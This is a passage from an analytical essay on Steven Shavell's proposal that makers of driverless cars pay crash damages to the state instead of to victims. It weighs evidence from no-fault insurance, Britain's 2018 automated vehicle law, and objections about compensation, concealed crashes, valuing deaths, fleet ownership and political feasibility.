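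No-fault became more expensive than the system it replaced. Insurance Journal (2010) reported RAND's finding that injury costs were 12% higher under no-fault than in other states in 1987, and 73% higher by 2004. RAND's *The U.S. Experience with No-Fault Automobile Insurance* attributes the growth mainly to medical costs. According to a RAND brief listed under *no fault automobile insurance*, no-fault insurers paid for more treatment and paid more for the same treatment. But RAND did not measure how much of the increase was a transfer of costs from health insurers to car insurers, so the total cost of treating crash victims may have risen by less.

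*How Does Tort Law Affect Consumer Auto Insurance Costs?* (2015) found that spending on car insurance fell by 12% after a state repealed no-fault. The paper used a national survey of household spending to compare states that changed their laws with states that did not.

This history suggests that MER could be expensive, because it would also pay medical bills without limit. Michigan's no-fault law required unlimited medical cover until 2020, when drivers were allowed to choose lower limits. RAND's *Reducing Michigan Auto Insurance Rates* found that the cost of claims under this cover rose from $141 per insured vehicle in 2000 to $277 in 2006, while costs nationwide were stable. Abraham and Rabin include small patient charges to contain this problem. Although a similar rule helped to make no-fault expensive, they still want the fund to pay before health insurance does, because makers would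 otherwise escape much of the cost of crashes and have less incentive to prevent them.

Liability to the state avoids this conflict. Health insurers would pay for treatment and control its cost as they do for any other injury, while the maker's payment to the state would preserve the incentive.

Critics also feared that no-fault would make drivers careless, since they would rarely have to pay for the harm they caused. Cohen and Dehejia tested this with data from all 50 states and the District of Columbia for 1970 to 1998. Most states that adopted no-fault made insurance compulsory at the same time, and earlier studies had not separated the two laws' effects. Cohen and Dehejia compared no-fault states with states that had only compulsory insurance, allowing for lasting differences between states and for national trends. They found that no-fault increased road deaths by about 6%, which would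 be 2,400 to 3,200 deaths a year nationwide.

But the evidence is mixed. When Cohen and Dehejia looked only at the four-year window around each change in the law, the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant. An early study by Elisabeth Landes had also found more deaths, but Paul Zador and Adrian Lund reran her analysis on more years of data and found the opposite. Two other studies found no significant effect. *The Incentive Effects of No Fault Automobile Insurance* (Cummins, Phillips and Weiss, 2001) used data from 1982 to 1994 and again found higher death rates under no-fault.

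Even if no-fault insurance did make human drivers less careful, it could not do so in a car without a driver. The effects on mileage and choice of vehicle would remain, but these studies did not isolate them. In Shavell's model, pure no-fault insurance is the same as having no liability. A's premium would cover A's expected losses, $3,750 a year in the example, and A would pay nothing towards B's.

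Shavell's liability to the state is in effect pure no-fault insurance with a mileage fee added. Victims would rely on first-party insurance and could not sue, even for the most serious injuries. A would also pay the maker a mileage fee of $3,750 for the losses A's travel causes to others.

### Other funds and the British scheme

Other writers have proposed compensation funds. Abraham and Rabin mention Kevin Funkhouser, who in 2013 suggested copying the federal programme for children injured by vaccines, and Patrick Hubbard, who discussed a fund run by car distributors. The law professor Tracy Pearl has proposed a fund for victims of crashes involving fully autonomous vehicles. As with MER, any such fund's effect on safety would depend on whether it charged each maker for its own vehicles' crashes or charged all makers the same rate.

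In a 2019 article, Kyle Logue of the University of Michigan argued for making carmakers pay for crashes involving any of their vehicles, including those with human drivers, without waiting for automation. Carmakers would then have a reason to install devices that prevent speeding or drunk driving, and perhaps to charge dangerous drivers more.

Under Great Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated vehicle causes a crash while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the people injured, including the vehicle's occupants. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. Victims therefore do not have to prove a defect, though the insurer may have to.

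If A's car alone caused a crash with B's, A's insurer would pay for the injuries on both sides, which is close to what Shavell wants A to bear. If both cars caused it, the insurers would presumably split the cost, and each would again bear only about half. The rule took effect in April 2021 but has applied to few vehicles. Parliament passed a further law on approving self-driving vehicles in 2024, which the government said in June 2025 it planned to implement fully in the second half of 2027.

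## How has the proposal been received, and do the objections hold?

The British scheme pays victims, and no official body seems to have considered paying the state instead. By March 2025 the EconPapers index listed 15 citations of Shavell's journal article, but few scholars have discussed the idea, and only briefly.

Wagner takes the proposal most seriously, in a short conference abstract. He thinks it is so outlandish that lawmakers are very unlikely to adopt it, but that the theory behind it threatens liability law as a whole. Finsinger and Pauly (1990) had argued that the best way to control accident risks is to leave all losses uncompensated and fine each party the amount of the other's loss. If they are right, Wagner writes, liability law has developed in the wrong direction for more than two thousand years, because its fundamental feature is that one party compensates another. He asks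 whether efficiency requires victims to go unpaid, and leaves the question open.

Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots II*, classify the proposal as decoupling, because the defendant pays but the victim receives nothing. They prefer a rule they call manufacturer residual liability, in which a careless operator or victim bears the loss, and the manufacturer pays the victim if both were careful. Faultless victims can then expect compensation, which gives them a reason to sue.

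But their model leaves out the crashes that concern Shavell. It assumes that a person has some control over the robot and that the victim is someone else. Under their rule, if two driverless cars collided and nobody had been careless, each maker would pay the other side, and the payments would cancel out as they do under conventional strict liability.

De Chiara, Elizalde and colleagues (2021), in *Car accidents in the age of robots*, come closer to Shavell's proposal. In their model, the maker sells a driverless car for a fixed price and pays for its crashes, so owners travel as much as they can. They propose that the owner pay a third party, such as the state, whenever the car causes an accident, though the maker would still owe the victim damages. Shavell achieves the same restraint on travel with the mileage fee, which their model does not include.

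### Compensation

Shavell expects many scholars, judges and citizens to object that his rule leaves victims with nothing, because they see compensating victims as a main purpose of tort law. He replies that first-party insurance is already widespread and compensates people more cheaply than lawsuits do.

Shavell is probably right that insurance compensates victims more cheaply than lawsuits do. Franzoni (2025), in *Efficient liability law with costly insurance*, reports that 30% to 40% of the price of insurance often goes to loading, the part that does not cover expected claims. At least 60 cents of each dollar would then reach policyholders. By RAND's 1987 estimate of legal fees, car crash lawsuits left victims with at most 55 cents. But Franzoni reaches the opposite conclusion from Shavell, arguing that strict liability should award higher damages where victims have limited access to affordable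 insurance.

Cheap insurance also doesn't help people who don't have it. Suppose a driverless car breaks the leg of a pedestrian without health insurance. She loses $40,000 in medical bills and $20,000 in wages, and the car needs a $1,000 repair. Under liability to the state, the maker pays the state $60,000 and she gets nothing. Shavell says the rule could in principle apply to any combination of parties, including pedestrians. If it did apply to pedestrians, she would also owe the state $1,000 for the car.

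As with MER, the maker has the same reason to avoid hitting the pedestrian whether the $60,000 goes to her or to the state. Withholding the money affects only her behaviour, by giving her a reason to take care and to walk less where there is traffic. Shavell concedes that conventional strict liability may work tolerably well when injurers and victims are different kinds of people, provided that careless victims lose their claim. The objection therefore holds for pedestrians and cyclists, since a legislature could pay them the damages and lose very little.

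The occupants of two colliding cars are a harder case, because paying them out of each other's damages brings back the problem Shavell set out to solve. But their losses can be just as severe. Someone who earns $50,000 a year and is left unable to work by a crash at age 30 loses $1.75 million in wages by 65, ignoring raises and interest. Health insurance would cover the treatment but not the lost wages. For those, the person would need disability insurance that was bought before the crash and lasts for decades. The law could require such cover, but Shavell does not say it should.

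The maker of A's vehicle could provide the cover instead, under the combination of MER and liability to the state described earlier. If the maker recovered both payments through the mileage fee, each crash would still cost A $50,000, and A would still choose the right vehicle and mileage.

This suggests an answer to Wagner's question. The money that the two sides pay beyond the damage has to go to somebody outside the crash, but victims can still receive compensation as long as their own side pays for it. The mileage fee for A would then be $7,500 a year instead of $3,750, and some of that would duplicate insurance A already has.

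### Hidden crashes

A victim who will receive nothing has no reason to sue, as Guerra and colleagues point out, so the state would have to bring every case itself. It would also have to find out about the crash. In Shavell's example, A loses $30,000 and B loses $20,000. A would owe the state $20,000 for B's loss and B would owe it $30,000 for A's, so together they save $50,000 if they tell nobody.

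Shavell relies on the vehicles' electronic records to prevent this, and would have the state require the systems that keep those records to report accidents.

But if makers are liable, the companies that owe the money may also control the records. Robotaxi operators in the United States already have to report crashes to the federal government, and Changing Lanes notes that Tesla has redacted the narrative of all fifteen of its robotaxi crashes as confidential business information. The other major operators do not do this. The redactions keep the details from the public, though, and liability to the state depends on few details. Officials would need to know that a crash happened, who was in it and how much each side lost, but not why it happened, which is what a company has most reason to conceal.

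The penalty for hiding a crash would have to reflect the chance of getting away with it. Suppose a maker owes $25,000 and the state discovers 90% of hidden crashes. A fine of about $2,800 on top of the debt would make hiding unprofitable. The fine would have to be $25,000 if the state discovered half of hidden crashes, and $225,000 if it discovered 10%.

First-party insurance would help the state check makers' crash reports. An owner who claims for a damaged car or a hospital stay creates a record that the maker does not control, and the state could compare these claims with the reports. Small crashes that nobody claims for would be the easiest to hide, but they matter least. Shavell's reply is therefore convincing for fully autonomous vehicles, provided that the state checks the records it receives.

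### Setting the damages

Shavell expects that assessing damages will not be unusually difficult. The state could make the process routine to encourage settlements, and specialised courts could hear disputes.

The rule can work even when officials make fairly large mistakes in assessing losses. Suppose, to extend Shavell's example, that they assess each $25,000 loss at only $20,000. A bears A's own $25,000 loss and pays the state $20,000, so the crash costs A $45,000 instead of $50,000. Under conventional strict liability it would cost A $25,000 whatever the assessment, because A would pay and receive the same sum. At $45,000 A still buys the safer vehicle, which costs an extra $1,000 but saves A $1,125 in expected crash costs. A would choose the more dangerous vehicle only if the assessment fell below $15,000.

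Overestimates can do as much harm. If officials assessed each loss at $50,000, a crash would cost A $75,000, which is as far above the true social cost as A's cost under conventional strict liability is below it.

Mistakes in individual cases matter less under Shavell's proposal than in an ordinary lawsuit, where a victim who depends on damages needs the right figure in her own case. Shavell's formal analysis shows that if losses vary by chance, people's decisions depend only on the average loss. A fixed schedule of charges would therefore work if it were right on average for each kind of injury.

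Deaths and pain are much harder to value than repairs and wages. Suppose a better braking system would reduce a car's yearly chance of killing someone in another vehicle by one in 100,000. The system would save $10 a year in expected charges if the state charged $1 million for a death, and $100 if it charged $10 million. A charge of $1 million might be reasonable as compensation for a family's lost income, but $10 million is closer to the value of a life that people's own spending on safety tends to imply.

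Decoupling has an advantage here because the state could charge $10 million for a death without anyone having to decide that the heirs should receive that much. Officials also would not have to value the lives of people in A's own car, because A would bear that risk directly and could decide how much to spend on reducing it.

Someone would still have to set the charge for killing a stranger, and a tenfold disagreement about it would matter far more than a $5,000 error in a repair bill. Courts face the same difficulty today, but in a lawsuit the victim argues for a higher figure. Under liability to the state, injured people would gain nothing by proving how much pain they were in. Makers would press for low charges, and a government short of money might favor high ones. Shavell's reply therefore answers the objection for property damage and lost wages, but it is too brief to do so for deaths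 and pain.

### When one company owns both cars

Parties who decide together would overspend on safety under Shavell's rule, and a robotaxi company decides for all its cars at once.

If two cars from one fleet collide and do $50,000 of damage, and the company bears the losses in both, it loses $50,000. Under liability to the state, it would also pay $25,000 for each car, bringing its total to $100,000.

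For now this would make little difference, because most of the cars around a robotaxi have human drivers. It is far more likely to hit one of them than another car from its own fleet, except perhaps in the company's depots. If 5% of a company's two-car crashes were between its own cars, the average crash would cost it $52,500, only slightly more than the true $50,000. The distortion would become serious if one company came to dominate a city's traffic. If half of its two-car crashes were between its own cars, the average would be $75,000.

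In principle, the state could solve this by waiving the charge when one company already bears the losses on both sides. It should still charge for losses the company does not bear, such as injuries that passengers claim for on their own insurance, unless passengers can judge a fleet's safety and choose their rides accordingly. The waiver would also remove the company's incentive to hide such a crash. That incentive would otherwise be strong, because a company that held both cars' records could hide the crash without needing anyone else to keep quiet.

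### The transition from human drivers

Shavell briefly considers a mixed system in which owners of autonomous vehicles pay damages to the state and human drivers remain under fault-based liability. He concludes that the human drivers would take proper care but travel too much, and that the owners of autonomous vehicles would have the right incentives. His analysis leaves out how people would choose between the two kinds of vehicle.

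A careful driver might expect 0.2 crashes a year in a conventional car and 0.15 in a driverless one, with a loss of $25,000 on each side. In the conventional car she meets the legal standard and bears only her own losses, or $5,000 a year. In the driverless car each crash costs her $50,000, for an average of $7,500 a year. Switching would therefore cost her an extra $2,500 a year, even though it would reduce society's crash losses by $2,500. If human drivers also paid the state, crashes in the conventional car would cost her $10,000 a year, so she would save $2,500 by switching.

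De Chiara and colleagues find a similar problem when they model the fault rule. Careful human drivers escape liability, so too few of them buy driverless cars, and the maker invests too little in improving the technology.

Making manufacturers pay more can also slow adoption. Obidzinski and Oytana (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules*, study cars that sometimes need a human to take over, and place Shavell's article among those that ignore users' psychological biases. In their example, a quarter of users overlook the harm their inattention could cause, so those users will pay less for a system that spares them from intervening. Strict liability encourages the manufacturer to build a more capable system, but also to charge more than those users will pay. Driver inattention will stop mattering once cars never need a driver, but until then it is another reason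 for caution about making only manufacturers pay.

A legislature could avoid discouraging the switch to autonomous vehicles by waiting until few human drivers remained, as Shavell envisages, or by charging human drivers as well. Charging them would bring back the concealment problem, since two people in older cars could agree not to report a crash.

### Politics

Groups that might otherwise campaign for strict liability would probably oppose Shavell's version. The American Association for Justice's *Driven to Safety* (2017) favours strict liability for a driverless future, partly because it would give victims "meaningful access to justice". The association represents trial lawyers. If damages went to the state, their clients would have no claim and the lawyers would get no share of them.

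The rule would also strike many people as unfair. If a car rear-ended a driverless car waiting at a red light, the owner or maker of the stationary car would have to pay the state for the damage to the car that hit it. The results would seem stranger in larger crashes, because Shavell's reasoning extends to any number of parties. In a pile-up of ten cars with losses of $25,000 each, the owner or maker of each car would owe the state $225,000 for the other nine cars' losses. The state would collect $2.25 million for a crash that did $250,000 of damage.

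Charging the company whose car was hit could prevent some crashes. Wansley (2021), in *The End of Accidents*, reports that the most advanced autonomous vehicles rarely cause crashes but often fail to avoid preventable ones that other road users cause. He would hold companies responsible for every crash in which their vehicles touch another vehicle, a person or property, whoever was at fault. A company that had to pay when its cars were hit from behind might, for example, program them to brake less abruptly with another car close behind. But a car stopped at a red light can do very little to avoid being hit, and opponents would put that kind of case to voters.

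In Shavell's example, liability to the state would also cost A $3,750 a year more than conventional strict liability. But the state could share its receipts equally among all residents, which would return about $3,750 to the average traveller. This would preserve the incentives, because nobody's refund would depend on their own mileage or crashes.

Wagner finds it easier to imagine lawmakers replacing liability for these accidents entirely with public fines. If the fine equalled the other side's loss, this would be Shavell's rule under a different and perhaps more acceptable name. A flat tax per mile might be even easier to pass, since drivers already pay tax on fuel, but to set it properly the state would have to estimate how dangerous each vehicle was on each road. A charge due only after a crash leaves those estimates to makers, insurers and owners. Shavell expects companies with large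 fleets, such as Amazon, FedEx and UPS, to take account of how the risk varies with route, time of day and weather.
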